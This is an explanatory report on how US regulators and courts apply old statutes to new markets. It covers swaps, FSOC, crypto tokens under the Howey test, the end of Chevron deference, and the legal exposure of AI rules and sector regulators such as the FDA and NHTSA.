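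The agencies took years to carry out the work they had been assigned. The first clearing requirement took effect in 2013. The SEC moved more slowly than the CFTC, and its swap reporting rules took effect only in November 2021. In March of that year, the investment firm Archegos had collapsed. It had used swaps with several banks to build very large positions in a few companies' shares, and none of the banks knew the full extent of its bets. The banks lost more than $10 billion. The SEC had held the legal power to require swap reports for over a decade, but regulators still had none on Archegos.

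### A council for risks between agencies

Because the next danger might come from something other than swaps, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to identify risks to the whole financial system, wherever they arose. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the other nine voting members are the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert.

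FSOC does not regulate companies itself. Its main powers are these:

- **Designation of firms:** by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary, it can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, if the company's distress or activities could threaten financial stability.
- **Designation of infrastructure:** it can subject clearing houses and payment systems to stricter oversight.
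- **Recommendations:** it can publicly advise a regulator to tighten its rules. The regulator must comply or explain in writing why it won't.
- **Information:** it can collect data through a research office in the Treasury, and it reports to Congress every year on emerging threats.

The first power closes the kind of gap AIG exposed, because a company no longer needs to own a savings bank for its whole group to come under federal supervision. In 2013 FSOC designated AIG, GE Capital and the insurer Prudential. It added MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, in December 2014, and MetLife sued.

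Judge Rosemary Collyer, of the federal district court in Washington, overturned the designation in March 2016 for two main reasons. First, FSOC's guidance had said that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but FSOC assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered only the consequences. Collyer held that an agency cannot depart from its guidance without saying so. Second, FSOC had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife, and Collyer held that a regulation is not "appropriate" if it might do much more harm than good.

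The first holding is ordinary administrative law, and FSOC could have avoided the problem by changing its guidance openly. The requirement to estimate a company's vulnerability is harder to meet. AIG had a triple-A rating until 2005, so an official who calculated its chance of failure that year would probably have found it negligible. If FSOC must show that a company is likely to fail, it will tend to act late, when designation may itself alarm investors, but if it may assume a disaster, it can justify designating almost any large firm.

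FSOC never settled that problem in court, because the Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018. GE Capital had already sold most of its American lending business and won its release from designation in 2016, which is the best evidence that designation can make a company reduce its risks. FSOC released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no company designated. In 2019 FSOC adopted guidance that favoured working through existing regulators and required it to analyse costs and the likelihood of distress before designating a company. It removed those requirements in 2023, under President Biden, but designated no companies.

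FSOC's recommendations have had some effect. In 2012, after the SEC's own effort had stalled, FSOC proposed recommending that the SEC tighten its rules for money market funds, which investors had run from in 2008. The SEC adopted reforms in 2014. They did not prevent runs on some of these funds in March 2020, but without outside pressure the SEC might have done nothing. FSOC has also drawn attention to new subjects, and its 2023 annual report listed artificial intelligence as a vulnerability for the first time.

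Britain's equivalent of FSOC, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, can order financial regulators to take certain measures, whereas FSOC can usually only recommend them. FSOC's members also run the agencies whose jurisdiction is at stake. They have a duty to look for risks that cross agency boundaries, but each has reason to resist a finding that their own agency has fallen short.

### An orange grove and a digital token

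In October 2022 FSOC reported a gap in the oversight of digital assets, which are tokens recorded on a shared electronic ledger called a blockchain. The SEC regulates securities and the exchanges where they trade. The CFTC regulates commodity derivatives and can pursue fraud in the commodities themselves, but it has no general authority over exchanges that sell commodities for immediate delivery. If a token was a commodity and not a security, no federal agency set comprehensive rules for the exchange that sold it, so FSOC asked Congress to provide for such rules.

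When the exchange FTX collapsed a month later, customers of its main business lost access to billions of dollars that the company had misused. But a subsidiary that traded derivatives under CFTC rules stayed solvent and kept its customers' money separate.

Whether a token is a security usually depends on the words "investment contract", which Congress put in the Securities Act of 1933 without a definition. The Supreme Court supplied one in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). Howey sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to people who lived elsewhere, and offered a contract under which a related company would tend the trees and share out the profits. The Court looked past the form of a land sale and held that these were securities. Lawyers divide its test into four parts:

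1. Someone invests money.
2. The money goes into a common enterprise.
3. The investor expects a profit.
4. The profit is to come from the efforts of others.

In July 2017 the SEC applied the test to The DAO, a kind of investment fund run by software. In 2016 its creators had sold tokens for about $150 million of ether, a digital currency. Token holders would share any earnings and vote on which projects to finance. A hacker then diverted about a third of the ether.

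The SEC found that buyers had invested something of value, since ether counted as money for this purpose, and that they expected to profit from a pooled fund. The fourth part was the easiest to dispute, because token holders could vote. But the SEC found that the creators and the curators they had chosen decided which proposals reached a vote, and that scattered, anonymous holders could not really control the fund. It published these findings in a report and did not bring charges, which showed the industry how it read the law without punishing anyone who had not anticipated that reading.

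### Two answers in *Ripple*

The report did not say which other tokens were securities, and the SEC left most of those decisions to lawsuits. In December 2020 it sued Ripple, which had raised money by selling a token called XRP. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres, of the federal district court in Manhattan, ruled separately on each type of sale.

Ripple had sold about $729 million of XRP directly to institutions under written contracts. Torres held that these sales were investment contracts because the buyers knew they were paying Ripple and expected it to use the money to make XRP more valuable. Ripple had sold about $758 million more on public exchanges, where buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another holder. She held that these sales were not investment contracts. She reached the same conclusion about Ripple's transfers of XRP to employees and developers, who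 had not paid money for it.

The ruling follows *Howey* in treating the arrangement, not the object, as the security; the orange trees in that case were not securities themselves. But it gives hedge funds more protection than members of the public, the reverse of what securities law usually tries to do. A buyer on an exchange could also have read Ripple's public statements and expected to profit from its work. Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, rejected the distinction between the two kinds of buyer later that month in a case against Terraform Labs.

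No appeals court settled the disagreement. Torres fined Ripple $125 million in 2024, both sides appealed, and in August 2025 they dropped their appeals.

The securities statutes' disclosure rules would fit some tokens poorly even if the law clearly covered them. The statutes require a company that sells shares to publish its accounts and describe its managers. Some blockchain networks have no company behind them, and a buyer may care more about flaws in the software than about accounts. Firms said they could not register even if they wanted to. In 2022 the exchange Coinbase asked the SEC to write rules suited to tokens. The SEC refused with a brief explanation, and in January 2025 the Third Circuit ordered it to give an adequate one.

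### A new policy and the first statute

The SEC's policy changed before it gave a fuller answer. Days after President Trump took office in January 2025, the SEC set up a task force to write clearer rules. In February it dropped its 2023 lawsuit against Coinbase, although a judge had already let most of the claims go forward. Congress had not amended the securities laws behind the lawsuit, but officials now read them more narrowly.

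Congress acted first on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, requires issuers to back every token with cash, short-term government debt or similar safe assets, publish the make-up of their reserves each month and redeem tokens on demand. It bars them from paying interest to holders. Issuers need a federal or state license, and those with more than $10 billion in tokens generally come under federal supervision. The Act also states that stablecoins from licensed issuers are neither securities nor commodities under the main federal statutes, which ends the argument over whether they are securities under *Howey*.

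A broader bill, the CLARITY Act, passed the House the same month by 294 votes to 134. It would give the CFTC authority over exchanges that sell "digital commodities" and leave the SEC in charge of fundraising by the issuers of those commodities. Two Senate committees share jurisdiction. The Agriculture Committee approved its part in January 2026 on a party-line vote. The Banking Committee postponed its own vote that month, partly because banks and exchanges disagreed over whether exchanges could pay customers rewards for holding stablecoins.

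In March 2026 the SEC issued an interpretation, which the CFTC joined, that sorted tokens into digital commodities, collectibles, tools, stablecoins and digital securities. It treats only the last group as securities in themselves. A company can still create an investment contract by selling another kind of token with promises about what the company will do, but that contract can end once the company has kept or plainly abandoned those promises. This approach is close to Torres's reasoning, and it gives firms far more notice than a series of lawsuits did. However, the interpretation cannot give the CFTC power over ordinary commodity exchanges, and a later commission could read *Howey* differently.

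### Enforcement or a statute

The SEC's defenders can say that enforcement was the only tool available in time. Companies were selling tokens to the public in 2017, and Congress did not pass its first major statute on them until 2025. Without new authority, the SEC could stop frauds, recover some money and warn others by applying the *Howey* test, which courts had used for seventy years. The Supreme Court had made that test flexible so that promoters could not escape it by inventing a new form of investment.

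The approach worked well against schemes that closely resembled the orange grove, but it was a poor way to organise a market. A court hearing an enforcement case decides whether someone broke the law; it does not write suitable disclosure rules or give another agency authority over an exchange. Even an aggressive SEC might not have saved FTX's customers, because FTX had built its main business outside the United States. And because so much depended on which cases the SEC chose to bring, new leadership undid years of work within weeks.

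A statute lasts longer and can create the missing tools, as the GENIUS Act did with its reserve requirements for stablecoins. The European Union legislated for the wider crypto market. The European Commission proposed a regulation in 2020 that applied in full from the end of 2024, so European firms had rules for exchanges while American judges were still disagreeing about XRP. But waiting for a statute leaves customers exposed and gives the firms with the most at stake years to influence the result.

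Congress's record on swaps also shows that passing a statute is not always better than passing none. The 2000 Act gave banks the legal certainty they had asked for, and it took a financial crisis to persuade Congress to change it. In 1998, the CFTC had asked for evidence while the market was still growing, left existing contracts alone and kept open the option of stricter or looser rules. Neither a lawsuit nor a permanent exclusion offers those advantages. Congress could have protected the contracts and still let the agency finish its inquiry.

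## Courts narrow the room for reinterpretation, 2000–2026

From 1984, Chevron deference gave American agencies an advantage in court when they applied an old statute to something new, as the FCC did in *Brand X*. The Supreme Court began making exceptions for the biggest cases in 2000 and ended the deference in 2024. Agencies can still reinterpret old statutes, but they now have to persuade a judge that their reading is the best one. For very large programmes, some justices also want Congress to have clearly authorised them.

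### Chevron's two steps

Chevron deference takes its name from a 1984 case about factories. In areas with dirty air, the Clean Air Act required a permit for a new or modified "stationary source" of pollution, and Congress had not said whether a source was a single boiler or a whole plant. EPA decided under President Reagan that it could be a whole plant, so a company could replace a boiler without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. An environmental group sued and lost. The Supreme Court told judges to take two steps in such cases:

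1. Decide whether Congress has directly addressed the precise question. If it has, its answer is final.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, decide whether the agency's reading is a permissible one. If it is, accept it, even if another reading seems better.

The Court reasoned that filling a gap in a statute often means making policy, and that agencies know more about the subject than judges do and answer to an elected president. The ruling also left agencies free to change their interpretations, as EPA had just done with the word "source".

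Deference helped an agency only if the judges found the statute unclear. In the two best-known cases about old statutes and new problems, the judges found the statutes clear, and both agencies lost.

### Tobacco and greenhouse gases

In 1996 the FDA declared that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. It relied on the same broad wording about affecting the body that it later applied to AquaBounty's salmon. The agency wanted to restrict sales and advertising to minors. Tobacco companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the FDA.

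The majority looked beyond the definition to the rest of the statute, which requires devices to be reasonably safe. The FDA had found that cigarettes killed hundreds of thousands of people a year, so the majority reasoned that the agency would have to ban them. Congress clearly did not want a ban. It had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, on matters such as warning labels, and in all of them it assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale. During those years the FDA had repeatedly told Congress that it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes.

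Environmental groups asked EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003, citing the tobacco decision. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that EPA had the power it said it lacked. The Clean Air Act defines an air pollutant as "any air pollution agent", including any physical or chemical substance that enters the air, and it lists effects on climate among the harms EPA should consider. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the majority read the definition so broadly that it would cover a Frisbee.

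The majority gave two reasons why tobacco was different. First, EPA could set standards for cars without banning them, taking cost into account and giving manufacturers time to comply. Second, EPA had no long record of telling Congress that it lacked authority, and its own lawyers had claimed that authority in 1998.

These differences are real, but they persuaded few justices. Only Justice Anthony Kennedy joined both majorities. The other justices who heard both cases would have let either both agencies regulate or neither, which suggests that the distinction depended on Kennedy's vote as much as on text and history. Wallach's theory, that judges accept a stretched reading when they think Congress is stuck, may describe Kennedy better than it describes the Court.

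Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. The new law required the agency to judge its rules by their effect on the health of the whole population, rather than by whether cigarettes were safe, a test no cigarette could pass. It also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes outright or requiring zero nicotine. These provisions suit tobacco much better than the device law did, but the FDA's 1996 restrictions on sales to minors did not take full effect until 2010.

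### How a remark about tobacco became a doctrine

In the tobacco decision, the Court said Congress would not have handed over a decision of such economic and political significance "in so cryptic a fashion". The Court relied on the same idea in 2014 when it rejected EPA's change to the tonnage thresholds for greenhouse gas permits. Scalia wrote that judges should be sceptical when an agency discovers a large new power in an old statute, and that the Court expected Congress to grant such power clearly.

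At first, the main effect was that courts stopped deferring to agencies on important questions. In 2015 Chief Justice John Roberts refused to defer to the tax authorities over health insurance subsidies because the question was too important, but he upheld the subsidies after reading the statute himself. In later cases, the government needed more than a plausible reading of the statute to win. Roberts listed several of these cases in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), and the government had lost all of them.

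| Year | Words in the statute | What the government wanted to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Halt evictions across most of the country |
| 2022 | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | Require vaccination or testing for 84 million workers |
| 2022 | "Best system of emission reduction" | Move electricity generation away from coal |
| 2023 | "Waive or modify" student aid rules | Cancel $430 billion of student debt |

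In the eviction case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention relied on the Public Health Service Act of 1944 to halt evictions during the pandemic, reasoning that evicted tenants would move in with other people and spread the virus. The Court replied that the measures listed in the act, such as fumigation and the destruction of infected animals, deal directly with the source of a disease. Congress had also passed its own eviction moratorium and let it expire.

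*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine". EPA had traditionally limited power plants' emissions by asking what a plant could achieve with better equipment or fuel. In 2015 it set limits for existing coal plants that their owners could realistically meet only by running them less, or by paying for gas, wind or solar power. Six justices held that EPA needed clear authorization for this, because it was a new use of a minor provision and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress had chosen the broad word "system" in the statute so that EPA could respond to new circumstances.

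Supporters of the major questions doctrine reasonably point out that members of Congress usually argue openly about programmes that cost billions. But the Court has never said how large a question must be to count as major. It also treats a novel claim by an agency as a warning sign, and any agency that applies an old law to a new technology is doing something novel.

### What *Loper Bright* changed and what it left

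The case that ended Chevron deference was about who pays for observers on herring boats. The National Marine Fisheries Service, which may place observers on fishing boats, decided that some Atlantic herring crews should pay up to $710 a day for them. The statute made boats pay in certain other fisheries but did not mention Atlantic herring. Lower courts deferred to the agency, and the Supreme Court reversed them in June 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court held that judges must use independent judgment about an agency's authority and may not defer to the agency "simply because a statute is ambiguous".

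Chevron's second step had assumed that an unclear statute could have several acceptable meanings. Now the court must find the single best one, as CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) explains. This also makes readings harder to reverse, because only a higher court or Congress can change the one a court has settled on. The Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling on broadband is an example.

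The decision left agencies with more influence than headlines implied. Under *Skidmore*, a 1944 case, judges may still consult an agency's view and must give it as much weight as its reasoning, consistency and expertise deserve. The Court said that a view is especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has held it ever since. Beermann, a law professor who had urged the Court to overrule *Chevron* fourteen years earlier, describes this return to *Skidmore* in *Chevron Deference Dead Long Live Deference* as exactly what he had asked for.

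Congress can also delegate a decision openly. Some statutes tell an agency to define a term, and others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The best reading of such a statute may be that it gives the agency discretion, according to the passage of the opinion reprinted in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*. The judge then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and explained its decision properly. FERC's duty to keep electricity rates "just and reasonable" is probably one such delegation. The ruling also left in force earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*.

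Old statutes can still cover new products under these rules. In March 2025 the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to uphold a regulation that applied the Gun Control Act of 1968 to kits for assembling untraceable guns at home. The act covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire a shot, and the majority found that at least some kits fit that description.

### A test that was not a device

Five days later, the FDA lost a similar argument about medical tests. Hospitals and commercial laboratories design many blood and genetic tests that they perform themselves. Since the early 1990s, the FDA had maintained that these were medical devices under a 1976 law but had mostly chosen not to enforce the device rules against them. The tests became more complex and widely used, and in May 2024 the agency issued a rule to phase in enforcement over four years.

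Judge Sean Jordan, of a federal district court in Texas, vacated the FDA's rule on laboratory tests on March 31, 2025. He held that a device is a physical product, while a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform using such products. Congress had passed a separate law on laboratories in 1988 and put another health agency in charge of it. The FDA had held its view that these tests are devices for decades, but that carried little weight because the agency first announced it more than fifteen years after Congress wrote the definition.

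The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the older wording of its regulations. The ruling left a partial oversight gap. Federal inspectors check whether a laboratory works accurately, but in most cases no federal agency has to check whether a test provides useful information about a patient's health before doctors start using it.

### Tariffs and the split over major questions

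In 2025 challengers invoked the same doctrines against President Trump's tariffs. He had imposed them on goods from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate … importation" during an emergency caused by a foreign threat. The total rate on most Chinese goods peaked at 145 per cent. No earlier president had used the act to impose a tariff. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorize tariffs.

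All six justices in the majority agreed on the ordinary meaning of the words. Many statutes allow an agency to regulate something, but the government could not find one in which "regulate" included a power to tax. The SEC, for instance, may regulate share trading, but the government conceded that the agency may not tax it. In IEEPA, "regulate" appears with eight other verbs, such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", none of which is about raising money.

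The justices in the majority disagreed about whether they also needed the major questions doctrine. Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett said that such a large power required clear authorization, and they rejected any exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Kagan and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), law professor Ronald Levin sees signs that the doctrine is in decline. He finds nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that the result depended on the doctrine, and notes that Barrett now describes it as an application of normal interpretive methods.

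Levin is right about the tariff case, but his conclusion is less certain for domestic regulation. All three dissenters in that case had joined the majority in *West Virginia*, and their main dissent would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine without abandoning it elsewhere. An agency that claims a large new power over American industry could still face six justices who want clear authorization.

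The government had collected more than $200 billion under the tariffs and has had to set up a refund programme. Trump has since imposed some tariffs under other statutes, and importers are challenging those too.

### EPA reverses its own finding

On February 12, 2026, EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public. It also repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for motor vehicles, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). EPA based the final decision on legal arguments rather than climate science. *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding* reports that these included a narrower reading of the Clean Air Act and the major questions doctrine. Agencies usually have to defend against that doctrine, but EPA used it to justify giving up its own authority.

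The repeal took effect on April 20 (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). States, health organisations and environmental groups have challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, where the case was still pending on November 19 (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). In September, EPA repealed its 2024 carbon limits for power plants and proposed to remove the remaining ones (Jones 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). Opponents have challenged that repeal in the same court.

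*Loper Bright* makes EPA's position harder in one way, because the agency can't win by showing that its new reading is merely permissible. It also has to overcome a Supreme Court precedent and some sixteen years of its own practice. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) adds that Congress never rejected the authority EPA claimed in 2009 and later passed laws that built on it. However, none of the five justices in the *Massachusetts v. EPA* majority is still on the Court, while three of the four dissenters are.

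If the courts accept EPA's reading as the best one, a later president could not restore the standards without Congress. State law might not fill the gap either. In a separate Supreme Court case heard in October, oil companies argued that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, bars Colorado communities from seeking damages for climate harm under state law. If both arguments succeeded, EPA could not use the act to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, but the act would still block the communities' claims.

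### Whose decision an old statute carries out

Judges who read old statutes narrowly often say that they are protecting Congress's role. Adler and Walker (2020) give the fullest version of this argument in *Delegation and Time*. They are concerned with when Congress gave power away, whereas critics of delegation usually object to how much it gave. An agency may issue a rule today under a statute that Congress passed fifty years ago, for a purpose those legislators never considered and the present Congress would not support. To overturn the rule, opponents must then get a new law through both chambers and past a president who probably favours the rule.

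Adler and Walker's main examples include the use of the Clean Air Act against greenhouse gases and the FCC's net neutrality rules. In a shorter article, *Nondelegation for the Delegators* (2020), they apply the argument to presidents as well. They cite Trump's 2019 plan to use IEEPA to impose a tariff on Mexico over migration, which he announced and then dropped.

Adler and Walker want Congress to put expiry dates or similar deadlines in more of its regulatory statutes, so that doing nothing has consequences. Every five years, Congress already renews the FDA's power to collect fees from drug companies, because without that money the agency might have to lay off staff. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can We Make Congress Legislate Again*, Adler explains that he does not want every statute to expire, because companies and the public have come to rely on some of them.

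Pierce (2020), in *Delegation, Time, and Congressional Capacity*, agrees about the problem but expects the remedy to fail. He thinks Congress is too polarised to renew complicated laws, so they would lapse and leave the government with no power over air quality or the internet. As evidence, he notes that between 1996 and 2017 Congress used the Congressional Review Act, the shortcut it later used against the FCC's privacy rules, only once.

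That evidence is weaker than it looks. A regulation stays in force if Congress does nothing under the Congressional Review Act. An expiring statute would put pressure on the people who depend on it, but even a deadline may not produce a considered revision. When the 2018 farm bill expired in 2023, Congress passed temporary extensions.

The political scientist Joseph Postell questions the democratic argument in The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock*. He suggests that an agency applying an old statute to a present problem may be serving people alive now rather than the dead legislators who wrote it. This is a good answer to the charge that old statutes let the past rule the present. It does less to justify a president who acts alone on an issue that divides the country, and the next president can claim the same right to reverse the policy.

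Blocking a new reading is not neutral, though. The Congress of 1970 never decided to leave greenhouse gases unregulated, because it was hardly thinking about them. If the present Congress is deadlocked, a ruling that it must decide the matter leaves existing policy in place and rewards whoever benefits from it, which is a form of policy drift approved by a court. Pierce still wants judges to uphold an agency's action only if they are convinced that Congress authorised it. That is a defensible rule for courts, but not on the ground that Congress will step in, since Congress took nine years to do so for tobacco and has not done so for laboratory tests.

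### Which AI rules are exposed

Kagan named AI in her *Loper Bright* dissent as one of the subjects on which judges would now have the last word. The decision puts some kinds of AI rules at much greater risk than others.

A rule that relied on a general phrase in an old statute to require every developer to get a licence before training a powerful model would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge. The agency would be claiming a new power under an old law, with enormous economic stakes, and opponents could point to AI bills that Congress had debated without passing. On Levin's analysis, such a rule would have slightly better odds than in 2022, but the agency would still have to persuade the court that the ordinary meaning of the statute's words supports it. The *Skidmore* factors that Beermann favours would not help much, because no agency has a long-held reading of its statute that covers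 general-purpose models.

Rules that stretch a product category are also at risk. The laboratory-test decision does not bind other courts, but a developer could use its reasoning. A company that only uses a model internally, or sells the model's answers online, might argue that it provides a service and has not put a product on the market.

An enforcement case against an AI company for deception, fraud or discrimination is much safer in court. The laws against these practices apply whatever tools the company used, so the agency does not have to show that Congress was thinking about AI. Rules about AI in products Congress has already named, such as medical devices or aircraft, are fairly safe too, especially where Congress told the agency to set the standards. The government can also attach conditions to its grants and purchases, as it did for synthetic DNA, but these bind only those who take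 the money.

Court rulings on measures based on national security are harder to predict. Three justices in the tariff case rejected a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine, three favoured one, and three did not need to decide. Lawsuits over AI export controls may force the Court to decide whether the exception exists.

These doctrines apply mainly when an agency acts. Courts rarely review a decision not to regulate, as the GloFish dispute showed, so an agency that doubts its authority over AI runs little legal risk by waiting. Outside the categories Congress has named, the agency's safest course is usually to bring a case after someone has been harmed. A requirement to test a general-purpose model before release would be much harder to defend without a new statute.

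## Sector regulators apply existing law to AI, 2019–2026

Agencies have done most of their work on AI in areas where courts give them the most discretion. The FDA reviews medical software before sale, road-safety officials collect crash reports, financial regulators require lenders to explain why they deny credit, and the FTC sues companies that lie about what their AI can do. In 2019 the White House asked agencies how far these powers extended, and most did not publish an answer.

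### An inventory few agencies wrote

In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which told agencies with regulatory powers to review their authority over uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, set out the details in a November 2020 memorandum, M-21-06. Each agency was to publish a plan listing the statutes it could use and the information about AI it already collected from companies. With a full set of plans, officials could have compared the agencies' powers and seen which risks no agency had claimed authority over.

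Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, looked for AI plans from 41 agencies in late 2022. About 88 per cent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan had not. The search covered only public documents, so it would have missed any plan sent privately to OMB. Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions and a shortage of staff who understood AI.

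The order left the White House science office, OSTP, to help decide which agencies had to comply. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that OSTP had not told agencies what it had decided. Some agencies said they had not known the requirement applied to them. GAO recommended that OSTP send them the list, but OSTP disagreed because the order required it to choose the agencies, not to inform them, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*.

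The Department of Transportation sent OMB its plan in April 2024. Agriculture, Homeland Security and Interior promised theirs by the end of that year, but none of the three had carried out any of GAO's recommendations by July 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still listed the 2020 memorandum among the government's current AI requirements.

In 2024, *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, by the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the policy group Governing for Impact, found that only the Department of Health and Human Services had answered the memorandum in detail. The report listed more than 80 actions that the White House, the Labor and Education departments, and housing and financial regulators could take under existing statutes. It left out the FTC and the Commerce Department, which were already using their powers on AI.

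The Center for American Progress's list is a useful catalogue of statutory provisions that agencies might apply to AI, but it does not establish that agencies have all these powers. The Center wrote it before the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference and did not assess how each action would fare in court. It also warned that some proposals might not be worth pursuing.

The White House took up the question again in October 2026, when Trump announced an AI task force with the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman among its co-chairs (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Another co-chair, Scott Kupor, suggested that the government might divide AI regulation among agencies (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and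 "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). To divide regulation sensibly, the task force will need much of the information that the 2019 order asked for.

### Medical software before sale

The FDA has the strongest powers over AI of any sector regulator, because most medical devices need its permission before they go on the market. By statute, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and that can include software for finding tumours in scans.

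Most AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The company shows the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often by comparing the two products' accuracy on the same kind of scan. Novel or riskier devices need a fuller review. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 per cent of the 1,247 AI devices on one list had come through 510(k). The process is quick, but a device can be equivalent to an older one without anyone having shown that either improves patients' health.

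Device law also assumed that a product, such as a pacemaker, would stay much the same after approval, but a software company may want to retrain its model every few months. The ordinary rules require a new submission for a significant change, so a company might leave a less accurate version in use to avoid the paperwork.

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* describes. For example, a company that sells software that finds possible lung tumours might want to retrain it on scans from more hospitals.

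1. In its original application, the company describes the retraining it intends to do, the data it will use and the accuracy the new version must reach.
2. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device.
3. After approval, the company retrains the software and tests it as the plan requires.
4. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the company wants to make a change outside the plan, such as detecting a different disease, it must go back to the FDA.

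The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into the device statute in December 2022 as section 515C. The section applies to every kind of device, not only to software, as the FDA pointed out in a presentation on its guidance. The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August. This part of the system therefore adds new law to old as well as repurposing old law, and the FDA's experience suggests that the old law alone would not have been enough. From 2017 to 2022 the agency ran a pilot programme to test whether it could vet a software company's methods instead of each product, and it concluded that it would need new legislation to do this properly.

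Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to almost any request, is harder to fit into the FDA's device review. Examiners can check a tumour detector against scans whose diagnosis they know because it gives one kind of answer, but a medical chatbot can give an unlimited range of answers. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, none of which used generative AI or a large language model.

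In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on how to assess generative AI medical devices and monitor them after sale. The paper sorts the devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supports that approach but wants the FDA to leave out software that falls outside the statutory definition of a device. Patients, hospitals and manufacturers were among the commenters, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *GenAI*, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, counted more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice.

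Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over a system that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors, and federal law bars the FDA from interfering with how they practise. A company could also cite the 2025 laboratory-test decision to challenge the FDA's authority, though its reasoning applies less well to software sold as a finished product.

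Most people who ask an AI system about their health use a general chatbot, and the FDA's powers over general chatbots are least certain. If a developer offers a chatbot as an all-purpose assistant and makes no medical claims, the FDA would struggle to show that the developer intended it to diagnose disease, even if millions of people use it that way.

### Cars and aircraft

Car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but include no test of whether software can drive.

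NHTSA therefore used its power to demand information. In June 2021 it ordered the makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person watches the road. Without the order, the agency would have had to rely on complaints and press reports, which seldom include what the software was doing.

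The order helped expose Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, for withholding information about a robotaxi crash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later recalled 950 vehicles to change their software and agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.

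The vehicle standards can also obstruct AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group sceptical of new AI regulation, points to a rule that a car's brakes must be operated by a foot control. General Motors asked for an exemption for a driverless car in January 2018. NHTSA took 15 months to invite public comments, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without getting a decision. The old rule delayed a new product even though no one had decided it was unsafe.

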